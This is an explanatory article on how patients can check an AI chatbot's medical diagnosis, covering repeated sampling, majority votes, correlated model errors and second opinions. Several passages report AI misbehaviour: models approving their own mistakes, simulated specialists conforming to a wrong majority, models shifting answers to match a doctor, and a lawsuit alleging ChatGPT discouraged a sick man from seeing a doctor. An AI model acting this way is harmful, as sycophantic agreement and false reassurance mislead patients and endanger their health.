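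Setting the temperature to zero removes most of the variation between identical runs, but the most probable word can still be wrong. The model in the earlier example, which gave "appendicitis" a probability of 60 percent and "volvulus" 10 percent, would answer "appendicitis" every time. Williams had a volvulus, so that answer would have been wrong, and repeating the question would no longer have shown that the model also gave other diagnoses some probability.

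A temperature of zero can also make the wording of a question matter more. Suppose a model gives appendicitis 51 percent and constipation 49 percent, and a small rewording reverses the two figures. With ordinary sampling, a patient who asked many times would hardly notice the difference. At temperature zero, every answer would change from appendicitis to constipation.

### When a model agrees with its own work

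Another kind of consistency is whether a model's judgments agree with its own earlier work. Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026), in *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, tested this in ten models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro. In one test, a model rewrote a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" became the right answer. It then had to answer its own question. If it chose another option, it had contradicted itself. In other tests, the model wrote an explanation or an example to fit a description and then judged whether it fit.

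This measures whether a model agrees with its own diagnosis when it reviews it, not whether it gives the same diagnosis each time it is asked. A model could give the same diagnosis in every fresh session and still reject it on review. The researchers checked reruns separately by repeating 200 of their tests five times. On average, 92 percent of the runs matched the most common result.

They then compared each model's consistency with how often it repeated known medical mistakes, taken from realistic cases in which doctors had confirmed that an AI model's answer was wrong. The more consistent models repeated more of the mistakes. Among models with equal scores on medical exam questions, each increase of 0.1 in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect, was associated with about 12 percent higher odds of repeating a mistake.

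The result is statistically significant (p = 0.036), but it depends on differences between only ten models. Within a single model, consistency on a medical topic didn't predict the number of mistakes on that topic (p = 0.66). The association also became much weaker when the researchers left out one of their twelve tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. The study was observational, so it can't establish that consistency causes mistakes.

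A simpler explanation is that some models tend to approve whatever they read. Such a model will look consistent in many of these tests, but it will also approve its own errors. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they couldn't fully separate this tendency from real consistency. Either way, a patient who pastes a chatbot's diagnosis back into the same chatbot and asks whether it is correct shouldn't be much reassured by a yes.

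## What does asking an AI several times tell you?

A patient can ask a chatbot for a diagnosis again from scratch instead of asking it to review its first one. The patient sends the same complete message in, say, five fresh sessions with the same model, with memory off and no mention of earlier answers, then counts how often each leading diagnosis appears.

It helps to decide in advance what counts as the same answer. "Appendicitis" and "an inflamed appendix" match, but "appendicitis" and "a bowel infection" don't.

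A doctor can't answer the same question afresh several times, because they would remember their first answer. Elmore's team came close with pathologists, but only by waiting at least eight months between readings. You can ask a chatbot several times in a few minutes, but it is less clear how much five matching answers are worth when they all come from one model.

### When does a second answer add evidence?

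Goldman's proof about the guru's followers helps to answer this. Suppose source X says that a hypothesis H is true, for example that the patient has appendicitis, and source Y then agrees. By Bayes' rule, X's opinion multiplies the odds of H by one ratio, and Y's agreement multiplies them again by another:

P(Y says H, given that X says H and H is true) / P(Y says H, given that X says H and H is false)

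A blind follower always says what X says, so both probabilities are 1. Their ratio is therefore 1, and the odds stay the same as they were after X's opinion.

Y doesn't have to agree with X every time for this to happen. If Y agrees with X 80 percent of the time whether or not X is right, the ratio is 0.8 divided by 0.8, which is also 1. Goldman calls such a source a "non-discriminating reflector". Y's agreement adds evidence for H only if Y is more likely to agree when H is true than when it is false.

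Goldman describes two ways a source can meet this condition. Y might reach a view without relying on X, as a second eyewitness would. Or Y might start from X's reasons, look for objections and agree only if none of them succeeds. Suppose there are two equally likely diagnoses, X is right 80 percent of the time, and Y catches half of X's mistakes without ever rejecting a correct answer. The ratio is then 1 divided by 0.5, or 2, so Y's agreement doubles the odds that X is right from 4:1 to 8:1, and the probability rises from 80 to 89 percent. If Y were a separate source that was also right 80 percent of the time, and the two shared no cause of error, agreement would raise the probability to 94 percent.

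### Can a follower's agreement count?

Coady's *When experts disagree* (2006) argues that Goldman's principle isn't true in general and that its proof rests on an illegitimate assumption. Alves and Posselt's *Desacordo e deferência a especialistas* explains the objection with weather forecasts. People who repeat everything a forecaster says may know nothing about the weather but be good at judging forecasters, and they may have picked this one because of a good record. Their agreement would then be some evidence that the forecast is right.

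An example with invented numbers supports Coady. You think a forecaster is equally likely to be good, meaning right 90 percent of the time, or to be guessing. Before you hear the forecast, the chance of rain is 50 percent. When the forecaster predicts rain, it rises to 70 percent. Your neighbour, who hasn't looked at the sky, would repeat a good forecaster's prediction 80 percent of the time and a guesser's 30 percent of the time. When you hear your neighbour repeat this prediction, the chance of rain rises to 79 percent.

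However, this example is consistent with Goldman's proof, because the neighbour isn't a non-discriminating reflector. The neighbour favours good forecasters, whose predictions are more often true, and so is more likely to repeat a true forecast than a false one. Coady is right that many real followers don't fit Goldman's description, at least while the listener is unsure how good the leader is. Barnett, in *Belief Dependence*, points out that the useful evidence is the follower's good opinion of the leader. Once you know that your neighbour has vetted the forecaster and will repeat whatever the forecaster says, hearing the neighbour repeat today's forecast gives you no further evidence.

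Coady's objection doesn't help much with a chatbot's second answer, because a fresh session hasn't checked the model's record and chosen to follow it. Another of Barnett's examples is closer to the chatbot's case. Millions of people tell a chicken's sex from the way it struts, a method that is right 90 percent of the time and that nobody misapplies. They all look at the same chicken and say it is male. You should be 90 percent confident that they are right, the same as if you had asked only one. Nobody copied anyone, but they were bound to agree because they all applied the same method to the same bird.

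A chatbot running at temperature zero is much like this crowd, because every session does almost the same calculation on the same text. At ordinary settings the answers can differ, so you can learn more from repeating the question.

### Five answers from one model

Each fresh session draws its answer separately, so the answers are independent, given the model and the case. If you knew exactly how likely the model was to diagnose this case correctly, seeing one answer wouldn't help you predict whether the next would be right. But the patient doesn't know that chance, and it is the same in every session. If the model is likely to get this case wrong, each answer is likely to be wrong, just as a coin bent towards tails is likely to land tails on each toss even though one toss has no effect on the next.

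How much a majority vote helps depends on how the model's errors are spread over cases. Suppose a model gives the right diagnosis 80 percent of the time on average, and a patient takes the majority of five answers. If the model has an 80 percent chance of being right on every case, and its errors are random on every run, the majority is right 94 percent of the time. If the model always fails on the same 20 percent of cases and never on the others, the majority is right 80 percent of the time, which is no better than a single answer.

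A real model probably falls somewhere between these extremes. The next table describes an invented model that also averages 80 percent.

| Type of case | Share of cases | Chance that one answer is right | Chance that the majority of five is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 70% | 95% | 99.9% |
| Uncertain | 20% | 60% | 68% |
| Misleading | 10% | 15% | 3% |
| All cases | 100% | 80% | 84% |

Taking the majority answer from several sessions helps when the model is usually right about a case and hurts when it is usually wrong. A patient with a misleading case has a 15 percent chance of getting the right diagnosis from one session, but only a 3 percent chance from the majority of five. Asking hundreds of times would bring overall accuracy close to 90 percent, because the majority would be right in nearly all the easy and uncertain cases and wrong in nearly all the misleading ones.

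The patient also knows how the five answers split. If the model's wrong answers to a case all name the same disease, the splits mean the following.

| Split | Share of cases | Chance that the majority is right |
|---|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 60% | 92% |
| 4 to 1 | 25% | 78% |
| 3 to 2 | 15% | 59% |

When five answers split 3 to 2, the majority is wrong about five times as often as a unanimous answer, so a split is a useful warning. But unanimous answers are still wrong 8 percent of the time, and about 96 percent of those errors come from misleading cases. If errors were purely random, unanimous answers would be wrong only 0.1 percent of the time. A patient who gets five identical answers can't tell which error rate applies.

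Someone could test the model on many cases to find out whether its errors are random or concentrated in harder cases. If the errors were random, the model's answers would be unanimous in only about 33 percent of cases, so a rate of 60 percent would show that some cases are much harder for it than others. Unanimous answers would also be more likely to be correct if the model's wrong answers named different diseases, because the wrong answers would then rarely all match.

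### How many independent answers are five samples worth?

A standard statistical formula puts a number on this. *When More Sampling Hurts* (2026) derives it for repeated answers from a language model, and *Diversity Combining for Multi-Path LLM Reasoning* (2026) derives it for votes. Suppose each of *n* answers is right with probability *p*, and *r* is the correlation between any two answers being right. The share of right answers then has a variance of

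*p*(1 − *p*) × [1 + (*n* − 1)*r*] / *n*

Independent answers have *r* = 0, which leaves *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*. The correlated answers are therefore worth as many independent ones as would give the same variance:

effective number = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

For the invented model, *r* is the variance across cases in its chance of success, divided by *p*(1 − *p*). This gives 0.066/0.16, or about 0.41. Five samples therefore count as 5/(1 + 4 × 0.41), or about 1.9 independent answers. A thousand samples would count as about 2.4, which is the limit for any number of samples.

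Goldman's ratio gives a similar result. The invented model's second answer is right 88 percent of the time when its first is right, and wrong 53 percent of the time when its first is wrong. If there are only two possible diagnoses, a matching second answer raises the probability that the first is right from 80 to 87 percent. A source that blindly followed the first answer would have left it at 80 percent, and an equally accurate independent source would have raised it to 94 percent.

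The effective number describes how precisely the model's general success rate can be estimated from a set of answers. It doesn't measure the accuracy of a majority vote, which can keep improving on uncertain cases after the effective number has almost stopped growing.

The correlation is also easy to measure wrongly. *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications* (2025) deals with models that repeatedly judge whether a response is correct. An accurate model accepts nearly all the correct responses and rejects nearly all the incorrect ones, so its repeated judgements appear strongly correlated across all the responses together, but this only reflects the model's accuracy. Calculating the correlation separately for correct and incorrect responses avoids this problem. Similarly, two runs that both diagnose appendicitis in patients who have it may agree only because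 they are both right.

### Majority voting on medical questions

In 2022, Wang and colleagues introduced self-consistency, a form of majority voting in which a model answers the same question several times, writing out its reasoning afresh each time, and the most common final answer is chosen. Nguyen, Kieu and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-agent LLM consultation increases agreement but weakens it as a deferral signal*, tested this with three fairly small open models on 1,272 multiple-choice questions from the US medical licensing exam. The last column of the table shows how accurate a majority vote over five answers would be if a model had the same chance of answering each question correctly.

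| Model | One answer | Majority of five | Majority of five if errors were random |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 66.8% | 71.5% | 79% |
| Qwen3-32B | 82.9% | 86.3% | 96% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 91.7% | 99% |

All three improved, but by much less than random errors would have allowed. Llama-3.3-70B, the most accurate, got less than a tenth of the possible gain. Most of its mistakes must have been on questions it tended to get wrong every time. The comparison isn't exact, because the researchers used a slightly higher temperature for the five votes than for the single answers.

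Nguyen and colleagues also measured how well agreement identifies wrong answers by pairing a question that a model got wrong with one that it got right. The wrong answer had less agreement among the five samples 74 to 78 percent of the time on the licensing exam and 66 to 70 percent of the time on Vietnamese medical questions. Ties counted as half, so guessing would give 50 percent. In a related comparison, models replied with only a letter and no reasoning, and agreement among three replies was barely better than guessing, at 51 to 54 percent. Asking for a one-word diagnosis several times may therefore tell a patient very little, because the model gives almost the same reply each time.

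In another part of the experiment, each model answered every question three times, playing a different medical specialist each time. Disagreement was again a warning sign. Qwen3-32B was right 90 percent of the time when its three answers agreed, but when they split two to one, the majority answer was right only 60 percent of the time.

But the three answers were unanimous and wrong on 8 percent of all questions, about half of those the majority got wrong. When the researchers ran the questions again, only 1.7 percent of the unanimous answers changed. Even if every change had corrected a mistake, more than four in five of the unanimous mistakes would have remained.

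A patient can't assume that a unanimous answer has a fixed chance of being right. Llama-3.3-70B's unanimous answers were right 94 percent of the time on the American exam but 76 percent of the time on the Vietnamese questions. The researchers switched off Qwen3's reasoning mode, and newer models with extended reasoning may do better on both sets of questions. All the questions came with four options, whereas open-ended diagnoses leave more room for wrong answers to differ.

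### Why the sessions must stay separate

Nguyen and colleagues then let the three simulated specialists consult. Each one read a short report on all three analyses and answered again. Qwen3-32B's specialists were now unanimous on 97 percent of the exam questions, up from 81 percent, but their unanimous answers were right 84.5 percent of the time, down from 90. The system's final answers were slightly less accurate than a majority vote of the specialists' first answers.

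The specialists had converged largely regardless of who was right. A lone dissenter with the correct answer switched to the majority's wrong answer 72 percent of the time, while one with a wrong answer adopted the majority's answer 76 percent of the time. This makes the dissenters close to Goldman's non-discriminating reflectors, whose agreement adds no evidence. In a simulation where only the mistaken dissenters switched, just as many votes ended up unanimous, but agreement stayed about as informative as it had been before the consultation.

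If a patient tells the chatbot in a third session what it answered in the first two, the third answer is more likely to match, but the match is weaker evidence. If the patient wants to discuss the competing diagnoses with the chatbot, it is better to finish collecting and counting the separate answers first.

### Errors that come back every time

Free-text answers are harder to count than multiple-choice ones, because two answers can mean the same thing in different words. In 2024, Farquhar and colleagues used a measure called semantic entropy to detect answers that a model had made up. The method groups answers by meaning, putting two in the same group if each implies the other, and then calculates the entropy of the groups. If five answers all mean appendicitis, the entropy is 0 bits. If four mean appendicitis and one means constipation, it is 0.72 bits, and a 3 to 2 split gives 0.97 bits.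 High entropy suggests that the answer depends on chance.

Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, looked at errors that this method can't catch. They asked 2024 models trivia and science questions, and sampled 15 answers to each question a model got wrong. They called an error self-consistent if all 15 samples gave the same wrong answer. On a scale where guessing scores 50, semantic entropy scored 82 to 92 at telling other errors from correct answers, but only 36 to 54 on self-consistent errors.

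That failure follows almost by definition, since the researchers selected errors that didn't vary from sample to sample. A score below 50 only means that correct answers varied more than these wrong ones did. The more worrying result is that larger models made about as many self-consistent errors as smaller models, or slightly more, even though they made far fewer of the errors that do vary. If medical questions follow the same pattern, repeating a question will expose a smaller share of a larger model's errors. This would fit the finding by Mancoridis and Hitzig that more consistent models repeated more clinical mistakes, though they measured a different kind of consistency.

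### Keeping only what most answers contain

An answer about a patient usually includes advice as well as a diagnosis, and researchers can take a majority vote on each piece of advice separately. In their experiment with misleading clinician's notes, Lopez and colleagues kept only the advised steps that appeared in more than half of 20 runs.

Filtering cut the average share of potentially fatal steps that the models repeated from 32.1 to 5.3 percent, and in 10 of the 21 model settings the share fell to zero. The filter was less effective against moderately harmful steps, cutting the share repeated from 54.6 to 23.0 percent. It kept 73.1 percent of the helpful steps that an expert had recommended and removed 20.5 percent. The models had presumably never suggested the rest.

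These figures exaggerate how much a single patient would gain. The 32.1 percent includes every step that appeared in at least one of the 20 runs. A step with a 10 percent chance of appearing in any one answer has an 88 percent chance of appearing at least once in 20 answers, so a patient who asked only once would have seen fewer of these steps. There were probably only 27 potentially fatal steps, too, since the percentages published for individual models are all multiples of one twenty-seventh.

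The filter works because many models repeated dangerous advice only occasionally and good advice more regularly. It fails when a model also repeats dangerous advice regularly. After filtering, GPT-4o still repeated 29.6 percent of the potentially fatal steps, and LLaMA-3.3-70B repeated 33.3 percent.

### What should a patient do with the count?

If the AI's diagnoses differ between sessions, the one a patient gets from a single session depends on luck. That is a good reason to see a doctor or have a test before acting on any of them. The patient can also ask what would distinguish the diagnoses. If the AI diagnoses constipation in three sessions and appendicitis in two, it may help to know whether the pain has moved to the lower right of the abdomen.

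If the answers agree, the first one probably wasn't a fluke, but they could still all share the same error. If Williams had forgotten to mention that he was vomiting, all five sessions would have lacked that fact.

The share of sessions that name a disease isn't the probability that the patient has it. Appendicitis isn't certain even if all five sessions name it, and a twisted bowel named in one of the five isn't necessarily 20 percent likely. To turn a count into a probability, someone would have to test that model on similar cases and measure how often it is right for each split, such as five to none or four to one.

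A majority vote also discards rare suggestions, some of which may be correct. In the earlier example, a model's next word was "volvulus" 10 percent of the time. If volvulus were the model's leading diagnosis that often, it would almost never win a vote of five, but it would have a 41 percent chance of being the leading diagnosis in at least one of the five sessions. A disease that can kill within days is worth raising with a doctor even if it comes up in only one session and the answer in the other four is constipation.

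## Is a second doctor or a different AI a better check?

Asking the same model again can't expose an error that it makes every time. A second source can, if it goes wrong on different patients. Amoei, Poenaru and Fraser (2026), in *Complementary Vulnerabilities*, argue that hospitals should judge an AI tool partly by whether it errs on different patients than doctors do. In their invented example, a hospital compares a doctor's diagnoses with a model's on 1,000 cases.

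| | Doctor right | Doctor wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 845 | 80 |
| Model wrong | 60 | 15 |

The doctor is wrong in 95 cases, and the model gets 80 of those right and 15 wrong. If their errors were unrelated, both would be wrong in about 7 cases. The correlation between their errors is only about 0.1, but it roughly doubles the number of cases that neither gets right.

Two sources are less likely to misdiagnose the same patients if they learned in different ways and have different information. The hospital that corrected Williams's diagnosis had a CT scan, which the clinic lacked. The second source should also make its diagnosis before seeing the first one.

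Even then, the errors are usually related, because some cases are hard for everyone. Amoei and colleagues describe a 1986 experiment on 27 independently written versions of a computer program. Across a million tests, the versions failed together much more often than they would have by chance. Similarly, mammogram lesions that radiologists find difficult tend to be difficult for AI too.

### What happens when the second reader sees the first diagnosis?

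A referral letter usually tells the next doctor what the previous doctor thought. In *Consistency in diagnostic suggestions does not influence the tendency to accept them*, 38 Dutch residents read eight written cases, each with a suggested diagnosis at the top. They had 75 seconds per case to agree or disagree with the suggestion. Half of the suggestions were wrong, such as Legionnaires' disease for a patient who had a more common bacterial pneumonia.

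According to the paper's discussion, the residents accepted 80 percent of the right suggestions and 52 percent of the wrong ones. The second figure is uncertain, because the paper's average scores imply about 41 percent. Either rate is high, given that 15 similar residents who saw the same cases without suggestions made the right diagnosis about 82 percent of the time. Four wrong suggestions in a row didn't make the residents who received them noticeably more sceptical.

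Suppose the first diagnosis has an 80 percent chance of being right. Based on these figures, agreement from a second doctor who accepts suggestions as readily as these residents did raises that chance to roughly 86 to 89 percent. In the earlier example with two possible diagnoses, agreement from an equally accurate independent source raised it to 94 percent. A specialist with more time might resist a wrong suggestion better than a resident with 75 seconds.

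AI systems can also be swayed by an earlier opinion. Amoei and colleagues cite an analysis of 58 cases in which a model answered either before or after a doctor. The model's answer included every diagnosis on the doctor's list in 48 percent of cases when it answered second, compared with 3 percent when it answered first. Amoei and colleagues also cite a trial in which wrong recommendations from a model lowered doctors' accuracy by 14 to 18 percentage points, even though the doctors had received 20 hours of training in using AI.

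To keep a second opinion independent, patients can ask the second doctor to look at the scans and results before reading the first doctor's conclusions. They shouldn't hide test results or symptoms for this purpose.

### How often does a second opinion change the diagnosis?

*Extent of diagnostic agreement among medical referrals* (2017) covered 286 patients whose primary care providers had referred them to the Mayo Clinic. The clinic gave 62 of them (21 percent) a distinctly different diagnosis and 188 (66 percent) a more precise version of the original. The other 36 (12 percent) kept the same diagnosis.

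Mayo Clinic's announcement of the study explains that doctors often recommend a second opinion because the symptoms are unusual or the condition is complex, so the 21 percent isn't an error rate for ordinary primary care. The researchers also took the clinic's diagnosis as final, so they couldn't detect cases in which the first diagnosis was right and the clinic's was wrong.

Other results vary widely. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* cites studies in which between 2 and 60 percent of patients got a new diagnosis; in general internal medicine, about 10 percent did. *Second opinions for spinal surgery* cites a range of 12 to 69 percent for cancer, but that includes changes in treatment or prognosis.

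A patient can't use these percentages to decide which doctor to believe. Suppose two doctors are each right 80 percent of the time, their errors are independent, and there are two possible diagnoses. They will disagree about 32 percent of patients, and each will be right in about half of those cases. A patient who always switches to the second diagnosis will get the right one 80 percent of the time, the same as by staying with the first doctor. The second opinion helps if the second doctor is better or has more information, or if the patient treats the disagreement as a reason to investigate further.

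Researchers would have to follow the patients to find out who was right. *Outcomes of second opinions in general internal medicine* notes that earlier studies in that field hadn't tracked whether new treatments worked or how patients' symptoms developed. Second opinions also have drawbacks, and *Patient-driven second opinions in oncology* lists delayed treatment, confused patients and extra work for doctors.

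### Is it better to combine several doctors?

With three or more doctors, a patient can take a majority vote. Ralf Kurvers and colleagues studied when this works in 2016, and the Max Planck Society's *Diagnoses* reports that the doctors should be similarly accurate.

If three doctors with independent errors are each right 80 percent of the time on a yes-or-no question, their majority is right 90 percent of the time. But if one is right 95 percent of the time and the other two 70 percent, the majority is right 89 percent of the time, which is worse than the best doctor alone, because the two weaker doctors sometimes outvote the best one.

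*Combining independent decisions increases diagnostic accuracy of reading lumbosacral radiographs* found the same pattern for X-rays of the lower spine. Groups were more accurate than the average reader, but they beat their best reader only when the members were about equally good. So combining opinions makes the most sense when nobody knows which doctor is best, as is usually the case for a patient.

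In *Comparative Accuracy of Diagnosis by Collective Intelligence of Multiple Physicians*, Barnett, Boddupalli and colleagues (2019) tested groups of different sizes on 1,572 teaching cases from the Human Diagnosis Project, an online platform where doctors and medical students practise diagnosis. Each person answered alone, and the researchers merged the group's answers into a ranked list. The right diagnosis was in the top three 62.5 percent of the time for one person, about 75 percent for two, 80 percent for five and 86 percent for nine. More than half of the gain from one person to nine came from adding the second. Pairs of non-specialists got 78 percent of cases right, compared with 66 percent for a single specialist working in their own field.

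Part of this gain may come from longer lists. A pair's merged list could hold up to three diseases, which gave it more chances to be right than a person who named only one. When the researchers allowed one diagnosis per person and one per group, groups of nine still beat individuals by about 20 percentage points. But if a patient sees two doctors and each names a different disease, the result is a tie.

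### Why do doctors and AI models do well together?

In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined doctors' lists with those of five models on 2,133 cases from the same platform. The models, which included GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus, are now old. Four of the five were more accurate than the average doctor, but adding one doctor's list to a model's improved the result for every model.

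The doctors helped because they made different mistakes from the models. Individual models left the right diagnosis off their lists of five in 34 to 54 percent of cases. A single doctor had listed it in 30 to 38 percent of those cases, most often in first place. Individual doctors missed the right diagnosis in 49 percent of cases, and a model listed it in 31 to 51 percent of those.

When a doctor and a model were both wrong, they were less likely to name the same disease than two models were. Their wrong answers tend to differ, so the right diagnosis usually moves towards the top when their lists are merged.

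Adding one of the two best models to a doctor's list also helped more than adding another doctor. So a patient with a doctor's diagnosis may learn more from a good AI model than from a second doctor, while a patient with a chatbot's diagnosis should prefer a doctor to another chatbot.

This conclusion applies best to written cases. Every participant had the same text, whereas a real second doctor can examine the patient and order tests. Zöller and colleagues also think the gains they measured are probably an upper limit, because the platform's cases were chosen for teaching. Newer models miss fewer diagnoses, and these results don't show how many of the remaining misses a doctor would catch.

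### Do different AI models make the same mistakes?

Chatbots from different companies are trained on heavily overlapping data, so they are less independent than they look. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on general multiple-choice questions with three wrong options each. When two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60 percent of the time on average, compared with 33 percent expected by chance. In a set of 349 models, the rate was 42 percent, compared with 13 percent by chance.

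More accurate models agreed on more of their errors, even if they came from different companies. Sharing a company raised agreement by only 2 percentage points in the first set and 7 in the second. One model from Google and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer to 99.9 percent of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them. A patient who compared those two models' answers would have noticed almost none of the errors they shared.

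Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend in 130 models. The more capable the models were, the more similar their mistakes became, even among models from different developers. The measure of similarity works like kappa, removing the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone. Some of the similarity may come from faulty answer keys, since two good models will agree on a correct answer that the key marks as wrong.

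A vote among many models therefore helps less than one might expect from their number. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that when models failed a question, they chose the same wrong option 87 percent of the time. A majority vote of 15 models was right on 84.3 percent of questions, while the best single model was right on 90.5 percent. The paper attributes the gap to shared errors, but the models also differed in accuracy, so the weaker ones may have outvoted the best, which can also happen with doctors.

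It may also matter less than people expect whether the second model belongs to a different family. If two models have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂, and the correlation between their errors is *r*, the chance that both are wrong is

*p*₁*p*₂ + *r*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, applied this formula to 15 open models that judged whether statements were true. They read each model's verdict from its internal activity. With one reading method, the correlation was 0.26 for pairs from different families and 0.36 for pairs from the same family. But the share of false statements that both models accepted was only slightly lower across families, at 8.9 percent compared with 9.8 percent within a family. With another method, the share was slightly higher across families.

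The formula helps explain this. If both models are wrong 20 percent of the time, lowering the correlation between their errors from 0.36 to 0.26 reduces the share of cases both get wrong from 9.8 to 8.2 percent. Lowering both error rates to 15 percent, with the correlation still at 0.36, reduces that share to 6.8 percent. For a patient choosing a second model, its accuracy therefore matters at least as much as who made it.

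These tests didn't involve patients. In medicine, Zöller's comparison gives some evidence that models share more errors with each other than with doctors. Amoei and colleagues give an invented example of a count of how a hospital's doctors and a model err on the hospital's own cases, but they know of no published count like it.

### What does each check cost?

The table compares three ways to check a diagnosis that came from a chatbot.

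| Check | Independence from the first answer | Cost | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same model, fresh session | Low: exposes only errors that vary by chance | Little or nothing | Minutes |
| Different AI model | Moderate: may also correct errors specific to the first model | Little or nothing | Minutes |
| Doctor who hasn't seen the answer | Higher: makes different errors and can gather new facts | Often a fee, plus the doctor's time | Hours to weeks |

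A different AI model is usually a better quick check than another session with the same one, provided it is about as accurate. Neither model can detect a tender abdomen that the patient hasn't mentioned, so a second doctor has the largest advantage when the diagnosis depends on a physical examination. But waiting to see a doctor can be dangerous if the illness is getting worse quickly.

### What if the doctor and the AI disagree?

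In *Responsibility, second opinions and peer-disagreement*, Kempt and Nagel (2021) propose that if an AI system contradicts the doctor in charge at a hospital, the doctor should ask another doctor. If the AI agrees, nobody needs to do anything more. In *Meeting the challenges of using automated second opinions*, their 2021 summary of the proposal, they warn that a doctor who sees the AI's diagnosis first might work backwards to justify it.

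In the 1,000 cases above, the rule would send only 140 patients to another doctor, instead of all 1,000. But it would miss the 15 patients whom both the doctor and the model misdiagnosed, assuming both named the same wrong disease.

Kempt and Nagel prefer a second doctor because two doctors can exchange reasons and take responsibility for the result. They don't think a good track record can settle a particular dispute. They imagine a doctor who consults a colleague known for precision. The colleague disagrees but dies before explaining why. In their view, the doctor may not simply adopt the colleague's diagnosis, because the colleague can no longer be responsible for it.

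The example is persuasive about responsibility but much less so about evidence, because the colleague's record is still a reason for the doctor to be less sure. Suppose a doctor is right 90 percent of the time and an AI system 80 percent, their errors are independent, and there are two equally likely diagnoses. When they disagree, the doctor is right 69 percent of the time. If a third, independent source that is also right 90 percent of the time sides with the doctor, the doctor's diagnosis is 95 percent likely to be correct; if it sides with the AI, the AI's diagnosis is 80 percent likely to be correct. So a patient can use track records and also ask another doctor, because the records determine how much the extra opinion should count.

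Doctors seem reluctant to side with an AI system. In *Medical Expectations of Physicians on AI Solutions in Daily Practice*, 162 doctors said what they would do if a doctor and an equally accurate AI disagreed. About 53 percent would ask for a third opinion, 44 percent would side with the doctor, and one person would side with the AI. When told to assume the AI was more accurate, 68 percent wanted a third opinion and only 11 percent sided with the AI.

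A third opinion isn't always practical. In *The Ethics and Epistemology of Clinician-AI Disagreement in Medicine*, Pozzi, Sand and Jongsma (2026) imagine a 75-year-old with a small blood clot in the lungs and a history of internal bleeding. An AI system recommends a full dose of blood thinners, while the doctor would rather watch and wait. Finding another doctor could delay urgent treatment, and that doctor might recommend something different from both.

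In this story, the doctor and the AI have different information. The AI draws on the records of similar patients, while the doctor has heard this patient describe bad experiences with blood thinners. Pozzi and colleagues argue that people should ask what kind of disagreement they face before deciding whom to follow. Here the AI's advice might lead the doctor to consider a short course of treatment, which neither had suggested at first.

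A patient can similarly look for the fact on which a doctor and a chatbot differ. Suppose the doctor diagnoses constipation and the chatbot diagnoses appendicitis. The doctor may have pressed on the abdomen and found it soft, a finding the chatbot didn't have. The patient can start a fresh session and include that finding but leave out the doctor's diagnosis, since some models change their answer to match a doctor's opinion. If the chatbot now diagnoses constipation, the missing finding probably explains the disagreement. If it still diagnoses appendicitis, the two are weighing the same facts differently, and the patient can ask the doctor which further finding would change the diagnosis.

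A patient can test an AI system's diagnosis by changing one fact and seeing whether the diagnosis changes. Kempt and Nagel doubt that an AI system's explanations amount to real reasons, but this test doesn't rely on those explanations. Because a chatbot's answers also vary by chance, it is worth running a few sessions with the fact and a few without it.

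## Does checking the answer catch the errors?

Patients and doctors can get another opinion from a fresh session, a different model or a second doctor. They can also check the diagnosis against facts in the four ways listed in the table.

| Check | Cost | Errors it can reveal | Errors it can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reread the facts the source used | Minutes | Missing, misread or invented facts | A symptom nobody asked about, or a true fact given the wrong weight |
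| Open the guideline it cited | Minutes, or longer to read it properly | A guideline that doesn't exist or covers other patients | A sound guideline for the wrong disease |
| Do a test that separates the leading diagnoses | Often a fee, sometimes radiation, hours to days | The wrong choice between those diagnoses | A disease the test can't detect |
| Predict the course of the illness and wait | Delay, which can be dangerous | A diagnosis that implies a different course | A wrong diagnosis that implies the same course |

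Patients can often check the facts better than a doctor can, since they know whether they vomited and which medicines they take. In Bean's experiment, people often left out important details, and rereading the message might have caught some of these omissions. Patients should also check whether the message includes their own diagnosis, such as "I'm constipated again". *Patient Cognitive Bias in Large Language Model–Supported Health Consultations* (2026) warns that a model may reinforce such a diagnosis. Only a doctor can check physical findings, such as whether the abdomen is tender.

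A test separates two diagnoses if its result would probably differ between them. Suppose constipation and appendicitis are equally likely, and a blood test for inflammation is high in 80 percent of patients with appendicitis and 40 percent of those with constipation. A high result raises the probability of appendicitis to only 67 percent, and a normal one lowers it to 25 percent. A scan that gives the right answer 95 percent of the time for both conditions would change the probability to 95 or 5 percent. A scan can also show a disease that nobody had considered, as Williams's did. A twisted bowel might also have caused a high blood test result, which would have seemed to confirm appendicitis. Patients usually need a doctor to order such a test.

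Waiting works best when the doctor predicts what should happen and by when. Say a doctor is 90 percent sure of constipation and thinks the only alternative is appendicitis. Laxatives bring relief within a day in 80 percent of patients with constipation, while 10 percent of those with appendicitis happen to feel better in that time. (These figures are invented too.) If the patient feels no better after a day, the probability of appendicitis rises from 10 to 33 percent, which is more than enough to justify a scan. But an inflamed appendix can burst during the wait, so the doctor should end it early if the patient suddenly gets worse.

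*When the Chatbot Becomes the Doctor*, by Yarza Navarro-Schär, describes a Florida pastor's lawsuit against OpenAI. The suit alleges that ChatGPT repeatedly called his symptoms harmless and discouraged him from seeing a doctor while he got worse over several weeks. In July 2025 he entered intensive care with a severe pulmonary embolism. If the account is accurate, his decline was evidence against the chatbot's answer long before any scan. If ChatGPT had predicted, for example, that his symptoms would ease within three days, he would have known when to stop believing its answer.

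### Do citations and explanations expose mistakes?

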